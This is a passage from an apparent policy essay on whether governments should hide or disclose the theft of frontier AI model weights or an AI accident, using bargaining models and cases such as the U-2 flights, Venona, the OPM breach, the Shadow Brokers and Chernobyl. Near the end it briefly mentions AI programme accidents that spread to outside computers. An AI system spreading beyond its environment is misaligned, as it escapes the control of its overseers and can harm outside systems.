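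Private notice does not guarantee the victim good terms. If the thief dictates the deal, it will offer barely more than 0.3, which is what the victim could expect from a contest. The thief may also use the warning to destroy evidence. Notice is most useful when the theft has made the victim's known position so unrealistic that the talks would otherwise collapse.

| Situation | True *p* | Least the state accepts | Most the rival concedes | Deal possible? |
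| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No accident or theft | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Accident hidden from the rival | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Small theft, detected | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Small theft, undetected | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Large theft, undetected | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | No |
| Large theft, detected, thief told | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Yes |

The table makes the outcomes look more certain than they would be in practice. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why war broke out in a particular case is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

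### Promises that the thief cannot make

Telling the thief that the theft has been detected helps if ignorance was preventing a deal, but not if the victim can't trust the thief to keep one. Fearon shows that this lack of trust can cause a war even when each side knows everything about the other.

Suppose the thief has the weights but still needs several months to set up the computing and learn to use them. It will be stronger later, and it cannot bind itself not to demand more then. In Fearon's model the two sides divide the stake again in every period, and a factor *δ* below 1 gives the weight of each period relative to the one before. Let *p*₁ be the thief's chance of winning a contest now and *p*₂ its chance later. The victim prefers to act now if

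*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)².

With *δ* = 0.9, a stake worth 1 in every period is worth 10 in total. Suppose a contest reduces the victim's payoff by 1, a tenth of that total, and the thief's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The left side is then 0.24 and the right side 0.01, so the victim acts now. An immediate contest gives the victim 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, while the most generous deal the thief can credibly offer is worth only 3.7. That deal gives the victim everything in the current period but only 0.3 in each later one, because the thief will then be strong enough to insist on the rest.

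In this model the victim attacks because it expects to have to accept much worse terms in peacetime, not because it expects to be attacked. Discovering a theft early can therefore make conflict more likely, because a victim that hasn't noticed the theft has no such reason to attack. A victim that plans to attack would also hide its discovery from the thief.

Fearon suggests that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. A thief could offer to delete the stolen model, but the victim could never be sure that no copy remained. Limits on the thief's chips or data centres would be easier to check. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes don't explain war on their own and are really commitment problems. This seems right for stolen weights. They may look indivisible, because the thief either has a working copy or does not, but the thief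 could trade its copy for something else if the victim could enforce the bargain.

The victim may also be unsure what the thief would do with the stolen model. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts signalling games by Fearon and Powell to competition between states over powerful AI. In the paper's version, one state gains a decisive advantage, and only that state knows whether it would prefer to use that advantage to violate the other's sovereignty. A thief might calm the victim by showing that it would hold back, but this would be hard for a state that has just stolen the model.

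### Allied support and the risk of exposure

A state's strength also depends on allies, which may supply intelligence, computing and help with sanctions or export controls. This gives a robbed state a reason to hide the theft from them, even though the thief already knows about it.

Suppose a theft leaves the victim's strength, *p*, at 0.60 if its allies keep giving full support. If the victim announces the theft, the allies worry about its security and share less, and *p* falls to 0.56. If the victim conceals the theft and the allies find out, they also feel deceived, and *p* falls to 0.44. Both ends of the bargaining range move with *p*, so the victim can expect its terms to worsen by as much as *p* falls.

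In hundredths of the stake, successful concealment brings a benefit *B* of 4 over disclosure, and exposure brings a loss *L* of 12. If *q* is the chance of exposure, concealment is worth (1 − *q*)*B* − *qL* more than disclosure. It pays while

*q* < *B* / (*B* + *L*),

which is 4/16, or 0.25.

After an accident, concealment can also win concessions from the rival. If these add 10 points, *B* rises to 14. If exposure would still lose the government 12 points, the threshold rises to 14/26, or about 0.54. Against the careful rival described above, who allows for hidden accidents, the concessions add only 8 points and the threshold is 0.50. So a government might sensibly hide an accident at twice the risk of exposure it should accept for a theft.

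The value of *q* should cover the whole time the secret matters. With a 5 percent chance of exposure each year, the cumulative chance passes 0.25 in the sixth year.

Joseph and Malis (2026) point out that observers can infer a secret policy from its results, without a leak or other direct evidence. They argue that a government can reduce this risk with a cover story, an open action that offers another explanation for the policy's success. Allies might suspect theft if a rival's models suddenly improved. If the thief had published convincing research of its own, they would have an innocent explanation, so the thief's cover story would also help protect the victim's secret. But before a secret policy has succeeded, public statements and actions may only draw attention to it.

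A government that conceals something may also be unable to get information it needs from those it is deceiving. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how strongly Germany was backing Austria's plans against Serbia. According to Fearon, he feared that the truth would make Germany look like the aggressor, weaken Social Democratic support at home and turn British opinion against him. So he avoided asking directly what Britain would do in a war and pretended to go along with British proposals for mediation. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have realised until 29 July that he needed to warn Germany more strongly. A state that hides a theft from its ally likewise can't ask how far the ally would support it against the thief, so it has to negotiate without knowing how strong its own side is.

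### Exposure as a threat

After an accident, the chance of exposure depends mostly on leaks, investigators and foreign spies. After a theft, the thief also has the proof and can publish it whenever it likes, so a victim that counts only the other sources will underestimate the risk. If those sources create a 0.15 chance of exposure, the thief needs to add only about a 0.12 chance of publishing to push the total past 0.25.

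The thief might also demand a concession in return for keeping quiet. In the example, exposure would cut the victim's strength by 16 points, from 0.60 to 0.44, but the victim can limit the loss by confessing. An immediate confession lowers its strength by 4 points and leaves the thief with no secret to use against it. If a late confession lowers it by 7 points, to 0.53, the victim should concede no more than 7 points for the thief's silence. The longer the victim waits, the more a confession resembles being caught, and the more the thief can demand.

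Paying may not end the matter either, because the thief still has the proof and can demand more later. Fearon describes a similar problem in Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny islands that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they feared he would use the islands to press for more, and this may have contributed to a war that both sides wished to avoid.

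A thief that carries out its threat to expose the theft may incriminate itself. It could leak the news anonymously, but the victim would then have less reason to withhold its own evidence. In the example, exposure improves the thief's bargaining position by 16 points, so the threat is credible only if the diplomatic and other harm to the thief is less than that.

These harms may be modest. The Strategist's *Not so risky after all* describes research that found that exposed intelligence operations rarely do much damage to relations between countries, and that serious consequences were associated with particular features of the operations. If the theft of a frontier model followed this pattern, the thief's threat would be fairly credible. But the theft might not follow it, because it could affect the balance of power far more than most spying does.

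The victim can also threaten to expose the thief, which might then face sanctions, lose customers or find it harder to buy chips. But to carry out this threat, the victim must confess late and lose 7 points, as in the example. The threat is credible only if the victim expects to win back more than that through pressure on the thief. It can expect less from that pressure if exposed spies usually suffer little.

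When exposure would cause both governments to lose more than they gained, each has a reason to keep the other's secret, as Washington and Moscow did for years over American U-2 spy flights. When only one would lose, the other can use exposure to get better terms. So even if both governments already know about a theft, it can shift leverage toward the one with less to fear from third parties.

### Accusing the thief in private or in public

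A victim that decides to confront the thief must choose whether to do so publicly. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, gave the best-known argument for doing so. He modelled a crisis as a war of attrition. For as long as it lasts, each leader can attack, give way or raise the stakes further. Giving way brings audience costs, the political penalty for retreating from a public stand, and these grow as the confrontation continues. A bluffing leader would want to get out early, so an opponent can infer that a leader who stays in is less likely to be bluffing. A private accusation creates no such costs and should be easier to dismiss.

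But the thief's leaders also answer to a domestic audience. In *Efficient Secrecy*, Kurizaki (2007) analysed a crisis in which both the sender and the receiver of a threat face such audiences. He found that a private threat with limited credibility can be as compelling as a fully credible public one, because secrecy protects leaders from the domestic political consequences of giving in. He illustrated this with the Alaska boundary dispute.

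For example, suppose that after a theft the victim demands that the thief close the data centre running the stolen model, and threatens sanctions that would do the thief 10 units of harm. Closing it quietly would do 3 units of harm, and closing it after a public accusation would do 7, because the thief's leaders would look weak. The thief gives in to a private threat if it thinks the chance of sanctions is above 0.3, but to a public one only if it thinks the chance is above 0.7. If going public raised the thief's estimate from 0.4 to 0.65, the public threat would fail despite being more believable, while the private one would work. If going public raised it to 0.8, both would work.

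There are other reasons to take private threats seriously. Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that a threat can damage the whole relationship between two states, so a state that cares little about the issue has a reason not to make one. An accusation of theft could upset talks about trade or arms control, for instance, so a victim willing to risk this would show that it took the theft seriously. Trager also cites Sartori's argument, in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, that states' threats are more credible because they need to maintain a reputation in bargaining.

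The evidence suggests that public threats are at most slightly more credible than private ones. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* reports a survey experiment in which American citizens judged how likely a country was to stand firm in a crisis. Both kinds of threat raised their estimates, public threats slightly more. However, officials rather than citizens would have to judge an accusation from another government. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* studies policymakers, using machine learning on more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963. It argues that officials have to pick out real signals from a lot of noise, and that private messages reach them more precisely and directly.

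Public accusations have a further drawback when the stolen object is a file. If the victim publicly demands that the thief delete its copies, and the thief says it has, the victim can't check. It must then either escalate or accept a claim that its own public may not believe, and so incur audience costs without gaining anything. A public demand makes more sense when outsiders can see whether the thief has complied, as with a demand to close a large data centre.

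An accusation still may not force the two governments into a confrontation, because the thief can deny it. *Denying the Obvious* compared how people in a target country reacted to overt attacks and to attacks that were covert in name only, and found that denials had a significant de-escalating effect. An earlier study by Pischedda and Cheon had found none. If the effect is real, even an implausible denial could reduce pressure on the victim's government to retaliate.

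### Whether publicity would help the victim more

Disclosing the theft might strengthen the victim, contrary to the assumption in the example so far. Allies can't join sanctions over a theft they don't know about, and other states may be less willing to steal models if they see a thief punished. Proposals to deter theft through punishment depend on victims being willing to act against thieves.

Suppose that the victim would lose 10 points from a second theft, and that publicly punishing the first would lower the chance of a second from 0.5 to 0.2. That deterrence is worth 3 points, so disclosure now effectively leaves the victim's strength at 0.59 instead of 0.56. If the victim gets no such benefit when its allies catch it hiding the theft, *B* falls to 1, *L* rises to 15, and concealment is better than disclosure only if the chance of exposure is below 1/16, or about 0.06. If deterrence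 were worth more than 4 points, the victim should disclose even if it could keep the secret forever.

The choice between disclosure and silence therefore depends heavily on whether punishment would follow. *Spotlight's Harsh Glare* accepts that publicising violations often strengthens international rules, but argues that it fails to do so in circumstances common in international politics. It adds that well-informed states can influence whether others learn of a violation, and should take the likely effects into account. If a victim announced a theft and then did nothing, other states might conclude that frontier developers were easy to rob and that the thief had gone unpunished. Publicity would then make a second theft more likely and strengthen the argument for silence.

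Publicity can also affect how safely states develop AI. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* models states that trade safety for speed as they race to implement a technology that could cause a disaster for all of them. Revealing rivals' capabilities can reduce or increase the risk, because states compete less if they learn that they are far apart but may compete more if they learn that they are close. News of a theft could make the race more dangerous by showing that the thief had caught up. News of an accident might make it safer if it showed that a state had fallen well behind, and could also warn the rival about a failure that it might otherwise repeat. Since a disaster in the rival's programme could harm everyone, a state that conceals an accident to win better terms may increase the risk to itself.

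A victim can build a coalition without telling the public. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, observe that states often withhold what they know about other countries' violations because they fear revealing sensitive information. They argue that international organisations can help by keeping such information secret. After a theft, a victim could show its evidence to a few allies or to a trusted international body, which could organise sanctions without publishing how the victim had traced the thief. If the victim also told the thief what the sanctions were for, the thief would have a reason not to steal again. The sanctions would not deter other potential thieves unless someone told them about the theft.

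## Historical cases in which the intruder already knew

There is no public case of a state stealing a frontier model, so the closest evidence comes from other secrets that one government took from another. In four notable cases, the intruder already knew what it had taken: photographs of Soviet military sites, American atomic research, the personnel files of American officials, and the hacking tools of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service.

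### The U-2 flights over the Soviet Union

The U-2 was an American reconnaissance aircraft that flew at around 70,000 feet. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Mission* counts 24 CIA flights over the Soviet Union, the first on 4 July 1956. The United States was the intruder, and the Soviet Union could no longer hide how weak some of its forces were. According to a once-secret CIA history (1992), the US Air Force had claimed that Moscow had almost 100 of its new Bison heavy bombers. The July 1956 flights photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them.

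Moscow knew about the U-2 flights from the start. In *The U-2 Program*, Orlov, a retired colonel of the Soviet air defences, recalls that radar followed each of the July 1956 flights, with some gaps, and that the fighters sent after them could not climb high enough. The CIA found that Soviet radar had lost the aircraft near Moscow and Leningrad, so the Soviets did not realise it had flown over either city. They also mistook it for a twin-engine US Air Force bomber, which the Soviet Embassy blamed in its protest of 10 July, *Soviet Note No. 23* (1956). The U-2 was a civilian aircraft run by the CIA, so Washington could truthfully reply that no American "military planes" had been there.

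The first Soviet complaint was public, although the museum describes the complaints as private. The Soviet ambassador told reporters about it as he left the State Department, according to *Soviet Protest Rejected* in the New Zealand newspaper *Press* (1956), an article that also included an Air Force spokesman's denial. Time's *Diplomats at Work* (1956) covered the visit too. Americans could therefore read that Moscow alleged overflights and that the Air Force denied them, but they did not learn that the CIA had a programme of such flights.

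President Eisenhower ordered officials not to mention the U-2 project to anyone outside the executive branch. He worried less about the Soviet reaction than about Americans learning that their country had broken international law. After the first protest, he said that "any loss of confidence by our own people would be quite another" matter. The Americans told the West German chancellor in advance about flights over the Soviet Union from his territory, and the Turkish prime minister agreed to host aircraft. The Americans did not tell the Japanese government when they stationed U-2s in Japan.

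Few members of Congress knew about the overflights, so Congress argued over how much to spend on weapons without the best evidence. When the CIA lowered its estimates of Soviet bomber production in November 1956, it could not say why. Some members suspected that someone had inflated the old figures to win money for the Air Force, or cut the new ones to save money. In January 1960, senators sharply questioned the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, about a supposed Soviet lead in missiles, and he again could not reveal that his figures drew on overflights.

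### What the Soviet protests achieved

Eisenhower stopped the flights on the evening the July 1956 note reached the White House. He allowed more from late 1956, but when Moscow protested again in March 1958, he ended them at once, and none crossed the Soviet Union for 16 months. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that he feared the Soviets might mistake an overflight for the beginning of an attack, setting off a nuclear war. Officially, Washington said only that it had been unable to determine whether any American military aircraft were near the Soviet Union on the day in question. Moscow called this unsatisfactory and demanded punishment for those responsible. Washington answered that it had nothing to add.

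So the United States gave way in practice without admitting anything. This fits Kurizaki's argument that leaders can yield more easily in private. The protests may not have been the only reason, though, since Eisenhower also wanted arms talks and a calmer dispute over Berlin.

The Soviet Union did not protest after the American flight of 9 April 1960. Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, later said that this silence was "virtually inviting us to repeat the sortie", and the CIA judged that it made the president more willing to allow another flight. The Americans already knew that the Soviets had detected the aircraft, because equipment on board had picked up their radar. A protest would have shown them only that Moscow still objected. A victim that says nothing to the thief can therefore encourage another theft, even when the thief knows the victim noticed the first.

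Moscow may have stayed silent out of embarrassment rather than to set a trap. Orlov served on the commission that investigated the air defence failure of 9 April. He remembers that Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was indignant because the failure had undercut his boasts about Soviet readiness. Many officers were penalised, and the air defence staff worked out which routes the next flight might take.

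### The cover story and the Paris summit

On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk. The CIA assumed that no pilot could survive a crash from that height, so it used a cover story that Eisenhower had approved in 1956. NASA announced on 3 May that a weather aircraft had gone missing over Turkey after its pilot reported oxygen trouble. If Moscow produced wreckage, Washington could say that the pilot had passed out and drifted across the border.

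But the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, had parachuted into Soviet hands. He had been unable to set off the aircraft's small explosive charge, which could have wrecked only the camera. On 5 May Khrushchev announced that his forces had shot down a spy plane, but he deliberately did not mention the pilot. The State Department and NASA repeated the weather story with new details. That evening, according to Orlov, the American ambassador overheard a Soviet deputy foreign minister say that Moscow was still questioning the pilot. On 7 May Khrushchev revealed that Powers was alive and had admitted spying. Eisenhower publicly took responsibility four days later.

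The timing made the exposure much worse. In February Eisenhower had told advisers that his reputation for honesty was a tremendous asset for the coming summit in Paris, and that losing an aircraft during sincere talks could ruin his effectiveness. Time's *High Cards* reported that he had planned to offer an end to the overflights in Paris, as part of a proposal for international aerial inspection, but had waited too long. When the summit opened on 16 May, he could only announce that the flights had already stopped. Khrushchev demanded an apology. Eisenhower had twice conceded the substance in private, but he refused the public humiliation of a formal apology, and the summit collapsed.

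Japan also asked the United States to remove its U-2s in July, and NASA stopped providing cover for the programme. A coup in Turkey removed the government that had agreed to the flights. The CIA had not briefed the new government, and project headquarters would not allow the U-2s there to take off even to keep them airworthy. When officials who were told in confidence leave office, their successors have to be told again.

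### Carson's theory of shared secrecy

In *Secret Wars* (2018), a book about foreign interventions in wars, the political scientist Austin Carson argues that a state may help a rival keep its intervention secret because both want to prevent a local war from growing into a much larger one. According to *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy 2019), Carson sees two main dangers. Hawks at home may force a leader to retaliate once they learn what the other side has done, and each government may misread how far the other intends to go. A covert intervention reduces both dangers. The public does not see it, but the rival's intelligence services usually do, and they can infer that the intervener wants to help its side without an open clash. If the rival then says nothing, it signals the same restraint. Carson calls this collusion, though it seldom involves explicit agreement.

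His best example is the air war over Korea, also the subject of his *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015). American intelligence concluded in 1951 and 1952 that Soviet pilots were fighting United Nations aircraft and that up to 30,000 Russians were physically involved in the war. Neither Washington nor Moscow told its public that the two superpowers were fighting each other. A review of the book in Goddard (2020), *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, gives a later estimate of 40,000 to 70,000 Soviet personnel over the course of the war and cites Soviet records in which 1,097 enemy aircraft were claimed as shot down.

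John Schuessler notes in Goddard's roundtable that Carson's theory correctly accounts for both the outcome and the reasoning behind it in 12 of 16 interventions across four wars. He also sees a tension in the theory, because if a larger war would be ruinous for everyone, hawks should have less influence and rivals should find it easier to understand each other. He suspects that the theory works because the stakes in these wars were moderate, so the great powers could accept losing, and he would not expect it to hold in a conflict over Taiwan. Jessica Weeks objects that a democratic leader who hides an intervention may look weak, or may later be accused of evading democratic checks. She adds that Carson explains one country's silence partly by the silence of others, which leaves open why the others keep quiet.

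The U-2 case gives the theory only partial support. Both governments feared a larger war, and Khrushchev showed the sort of restraint Carson describes. When he visited the United States in September 1959, two months after the latest overflight, he boasted to Eisenhower about missiles but did not mention the flights. However, Carson told his reviewers that he had designed the theory for crises or wars already under way, and the U-2 flew in peacetime for most of the programme.

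Soviet behaviour also fits another explanation. Moscow publicised the first overflights within a week. When an American spy balloon came down in Poland in 1958, the Soviets showed the equipment to the world's press in Moscow, and in 1960 they exhibited the wreckage of the U-2. The Soviet government seems to have published what it could prove and disliked publicising what it couldn't stop, rather than sharing a secret to keep the peace. In American Heritage's *Day We Shot Down U-2*, Khrushchev's son Sergei gives a related reason for secrecy. He says his father refused to let American planes inspect Soviet territory because the West might be tempted to attack if it saw how weak the country was. Eisenhower's fear about publicity doesn't closely match Carson's account either. He worried that Americans would be shocked by their own government's actions, not that they would demand a tougher response.

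A government whose developer had a model stolen could share Khrushchev's motives. It might keep quiet because the developer's defences had failed, then go public as soon as it had evidence to show, such as a captured server running the copy. It is less certain that it would keep the thief's secret to avoid escalation. Schuessler's objection would apply if both sides thought the model could determine which of them led the world.

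### Venona and the theft of atomic secrets

During the Second World War, the Soviet Union stole American research on the atomic bomb. In February 1943, the US Army began trying to read Soviet diplomatic cables, in a project later called Venona. The Soviets encrypted the cables with pages of random numbers, which should have made them unbreakable as long as each page was used only once. But Soviet clerks had made duplicates of some pages, which allowed the codebreakers to decrypt parts of some cables. In December 1946, Meredith Gardner read part of a 1944 cable listing scientists who worked on the bomb.

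The Soviet Union learned that the Americans had found evidence of its spying through the Venona codebreaking project. William Weisband, a linguist who worked with the codebreakers, was a Soviet agent and probably warned Moscow by 1948. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who also spied for Moscow, received Venona material after he was posted to Washington in 1949. In the later Farewell operation, by contrast, Moscow did not know that the West had found out what its spies were stealing.

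By 1951 both men were under suspicion, so American officials had good reason to think that Moscow knew about Venona. They still kept Venona secret from the public until July 1995. Secrecy still had some value against Moscow, which did not know exactly which cables the Americans had read or would read next. Moscow could not protect its old cables by changing its codes, because the Americans already had copies. The codebreakers kept working on them until 1980.

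The Venona cables helped investigators identify Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the bomb, and then Julius Rosenberg. Prosecutors convicted both men without revealing the cables, with the help of confessions. This method failed when investigators could not get a confession. Theodore Hall, another physicist from the bomb project, did not confess when the FBI questioned him in 1951, and he was never charged. The secrecy also kept the best evidence of Rosenberg's spying from the public, which argued for decades after his execution in 1953 about whether he had been a spy.

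The army may also have kept Venona secret from President Harry Truman. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who led a commission on government secrecy in the 1990s, concluded that it never told him. Moynihan relied on an FBI memorandum from October 1949, in which General Omar Bradley took personal responsibility for informing the president if the contents required it. The memorandum shows that Bradley controlled the decision, but not whether he told Truman. Jerrold and Leona Schecter argued in *Sacred Secrets* (2002) that Truman had been briefed. Either way, FBI reports gave the White House some of the findings without saying that they came from Soviet cables. Truman distrusted the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, so he had less reason to believe the reports if he did not know their source.

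### The Office of Personnel Management

In 2015 the American government disclosed a theft but avoided formally naming the thief. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps federal employees' records, discovered in April that intruders had been in its systems. On 4 June it announced that they had taken the personnel records of about 4.2 million people. In July it added that they had also taken the background investigation records of 21.5 million people, including forms on which applicants for security clearances described their finances, relatives and foreign contacts. The intruders also took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints.

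The government could hardly have kept this theft secret for long, because it owed the victims a warning and offered them protection against identity theft. But it did not formally accuse anyone, though James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the "leading suspect" in June. The Washington Post reported in July that one reason was reluctance to reveal the evidence investigators had gathered. Officials also saw the theft as ordinary espionage that they would have carried out themselves. China denied responsibility. In September, the two presidents agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its companies, but this did not cover files like OPM's. In 2020, the American attorney general, William Barr, publicly attributed the theft to China.

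Withholding a formal accusation preserved some evidence and left room for the September agreement. It had little effect on what third parties believed, since officials had already told reporters whom they suspected, but those press reports did not commit the government to retaliate.

Earlier events in the OPM case show the danger of watching an intruder in secret. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2016 that OPM had learned of a first intruder in March 2014 and watched it for about two months before expelling it. During that time, a second intruder got in with a contractor's login details. The expulsion missed the second intruder, which was still inside when newspapers revealed the 2014 breach that July. It copied the background files that summer, and those were far more valuable than the information OPM had gained by watching the first intruder.

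### The Shadow Brokers and WannaCry

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Nobody has publicly established who they were, though many officials suspected Russia. Some of the tools exploited flaws that the manufacturers of widely used products did not know about. Until the manufacturers fixed those flaws, anyone with the tools could attack their customers.

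The NSA may have known for years that some of its tools were exposed. In September 2016 Reuters, citing people close to the investigation, reported that an NSA operative had left tools exposed on a remote computer about three years earlier. The agency did not warn the manufacturers whose products the tools exploited. Instead it watched for signs that foreign spies or criminals were using the tools, and saw none. By staying silent, the agency kept the tools useful for its own operations and might have learned whom a rival was targeting, but it left the manufacturers' customers at risk without their knowledge.

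The NSA warned Microsoft about EternalBlue, a tool that could take over Windows computers through a flaw in their file-sharing software. Neither has published the date of the warning, but press accounts place it in early 2017, after the NSA learned the tool had been stolen. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March without saying who had reported the flaw. The Shadow Brokers published the tool on 14 April. On 12 May someone used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked files and demanded payment. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. The United States later blamed North Korea.

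The private warning probably prevented a much worse outcome, since without it there would have been no fix when the tool became public. But the warning went only to Microsoft, whose customers had to decide how urgently to install the fix without knowing that someone had stolen a working attack tool. Many had not installed it two months later. A public warning might have hurried them, but it would also have told other attackers where to look. Microsoft did not offer the fix for free on older systems such as Windows XP until the attack had begun.

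The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a group widely linked to China had used versions of NSA tools as early as March 2016, months before the first Shadow Brokers release. The NSA could not assume that only the thief it knew about had its tools.

A warning about a stolen AI model would have to be different, because no fix can disable the copy. But hospitals or software companies could prepare for what the model could do, especially if it was good at finding flaws in their systems. The harm from concealing the theft would depend on how much they could have done with a warning.

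### How long the secrets lasted

| Case | Kept ignorant | How long | Who ended the silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U-2 | American public and most of Congress | Almost 4 years | The Soviet Union, as victim |
| Venona | American public, perhaps Truman | About 49 years from Gardner's breakthrough | The United States |
| OPM | People in the files | About 7 weeks from the April discovery | The United States |
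| NSA tools | Manufacturers and users | About 3 years for some tools, if Reuters's sources were right | The thief |

These differences depend largely on who else had proof and could gain from publishing it. Moscow knew about Venona but could not expose it without admitting to atomic spying, so it had a strong reason to keep the secret. Khrushchev had a pilot and a wrecked aircraft, and his country was the injured party. The Shadow Brokers could publish anonymously, as the thief of a model could.

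The cases can't show how often concealment works, because historians don't know about the thefts that stayed secret. If governments hid 60 thefts and 15 came out, a historian would know only of the 15 failures, even though concealment had worked in the other 45 cases. The known cases also probably include too many secrets that had many witnesses or left physical wreckage, and a copied file may leave neither. Commercial cases have the same problem. OpenAI told its staff about a 2023 intrusion, but the public learned of it only when a newspaper reported it in 2024.

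Archives correct the public record slowly and unevenly. We know Venona was a long success only because the US government chose to release the records. The National Security Archive obtained a much fuller version of the CIA's U-2 history through a request made in 2005, nearly half a century after the first flight, and some pages are still blank. Dan Reiter, in Goddard's roundtable, warns that governments often conceal or destroy records of secret operations. He expects the evidence to be thinnest for recent operations, small ones, and those of authoritarian states. The known cases therefore probably exaggerate how often secrets come out, and are a better guide to how Washington would behave after losing a model than to how Beijing or Moscow would.

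Exposure may also have become more likely since the Cold War. Winter-Levy points to commercial satellite images, social media and private investigators such as Bellingcat, which identified Russian agents suspected of a poisoning in Britain. These methods work well on people and aircraft that leave public traces, but they would help much less with a model running on a private computer, where the evidence would have to come from an insider, a spy or the thief.

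## Historical cases of hidden accidents and hidden detection

A state can hope to keep an accident on its own territory secret from everyone, including its rival. The Soviet Union tried to do this after the nuclear disasters near Kyshtym in 1957 and at Chernobyl in 1986. The United States found out about both, but after very different delays, and it responded differently to each.

### Two days of silence after Chernobyl

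A reactor at Chernobyl, a nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The leaders in Moscow did not know at first how bad it was. The National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), a collection of Soviet and American documents, includes the diary of a member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. He recorded that the plant's director had reported the fire out and the reactor undamaged. Makukhin passed on the health ministry's view that nobody needed to leave the nearby city of Pripyat in a note to Moscow, *Concerning accident unit no 4 of Chernobyl AEhS atomic power station*. Better information soon arrived, and officials evacuated the city on 27 April but still told other countries nothing.

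On 28 April, staff at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden found radioactive dust on a worker's shoes. Managers suspected a leak at the plant and evacuated about 600 people, according to RFE/RL's *Chernobyl a radioactive emergency alarm has come from Denmark*. But instruments elsewhere in Sweden, Finland and Norway also showed high readings, and Swedish experts used wind data to trace the source to the Soviet Union. Ukrinform's *Chornobyl* dates the first Swedish readings to 27 April.

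Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation and got none. A 1986 press report quoted in Bowdoin College's *Chernobyl in the News April-May 1986* says Sweden spent a full day demanding information before Moscow issued a 44-word statement. According to Ukrinform, Sweden had threatened to take the matter to the International Atomic Energy Agency. A Soviet newsreader read the statement in 14 seconds on that evening's television news. In it, Moscow admitted an accident and promised aid to those affected, but did not say how serious the accident was. According to *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant*, a newspaper report from that day, the Soviet Union had never before officially disclosed a nuclear accident.

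The United States seems to have known no more than anyone else about the Chernobyl explosion until the radiation reached Scandinavia. A timeline from Cal State LA says American satellites first photographed the damage on 29 April, three days after the explosion. On 30 April, the Bulgarian news agency BTA reported that the White House had called on Moscow to inform the world about the consequences. Washington's private estimates show that it was guessing. The public demand is weaker evidence, because Washington might have made it to embarrass Moscow even if it had known the answers.

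### What the silence cost Moscow

On the day Moscow announced the Chernobyl accident, Christensen's *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident* (1986) reported that Western diplomats feared many deaths. Moscow said two people had died. American analysts wrote in a classified memo that the whole intelligence community considered this "preposterous". They guessed that about 100 people had been close to the reactor, and noted fire engines in the satellite images. In fact, two people had died on the first day. Few people had been on the night shift, and the fire engines had arrived after the explosion.

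Moscow told the truth about the number of deaths on the first day of the Chernobyl accident, but American analysts did not believe it. The Soviet government had stayed silent for two days and admitted the accident only after other countries measured the fallout. The analysts might have doubted the figure anyway, since the Soviet Union had been secretive for decades, but the delay probably made them more suspicious.

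The Americans were careful about using their advantage. Jack Matlock, an official on the National Security Council staff, called the Soviet response a "PR fiasco" in a memo about arms control. He thought the United States could benefit from it indirectly, but warned that exploiting it too openly could annoy the European public and corner the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in the negotiations. He also expected anti-nuclear feeling to rise generally, which would be awkward for the United States because it had its own reactors and nuclear weapons.

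*They didn't want to believe that the irreparable had happened* points out that Gorbachev announced glasnost, his policy of openness, in February 1986, two months before the Chernobyl explosion. The accident seems to have pushed him to apply the policy to nuclear safety. He told the Politburo that it must inform the West and the other socialist countries, especially since some of them used reactors that the Soviet Union had supplied. In August, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts in Vienna a long account of the accident. In September, the Soviet Union signed a new convention obliging states to give early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries.

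This openness had limits. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020), the second volume of documents, shows that the head of the Soviet investigation told the Politburo on 3 July that reactors of this type were potentially dangerous. But in Vienna the next month, the Soviet delegation mainly blamed the operators.

Moscow was least open with its own citizens. On 8 May the health ministry raised the permitted radiation dose tenfold, and by up to fifty times in special cases. Secret minutes from 12 May record 10,198 people in hospital for examination or treatment. Alla Yaroshinskaya, a journalist and member of parliament who copied the minutes in 1991, says hospitals then began discharging people in large numbers and attributes their sudden "recovery" to the new limits. Other governments already knew the reactor had exploded, so most of what Moscow was still hiding, such as how many people were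 ill and how much food was contaminated, mattered most to people living nearby.

An accident in an AI programme might release nothing a neighbouring country could measure, unless it spread to outside computers, as some did in 2026. Without a measurable release, a rival might take much longer than two days to notice the accident.

### What the CIA knew about Kyshtym

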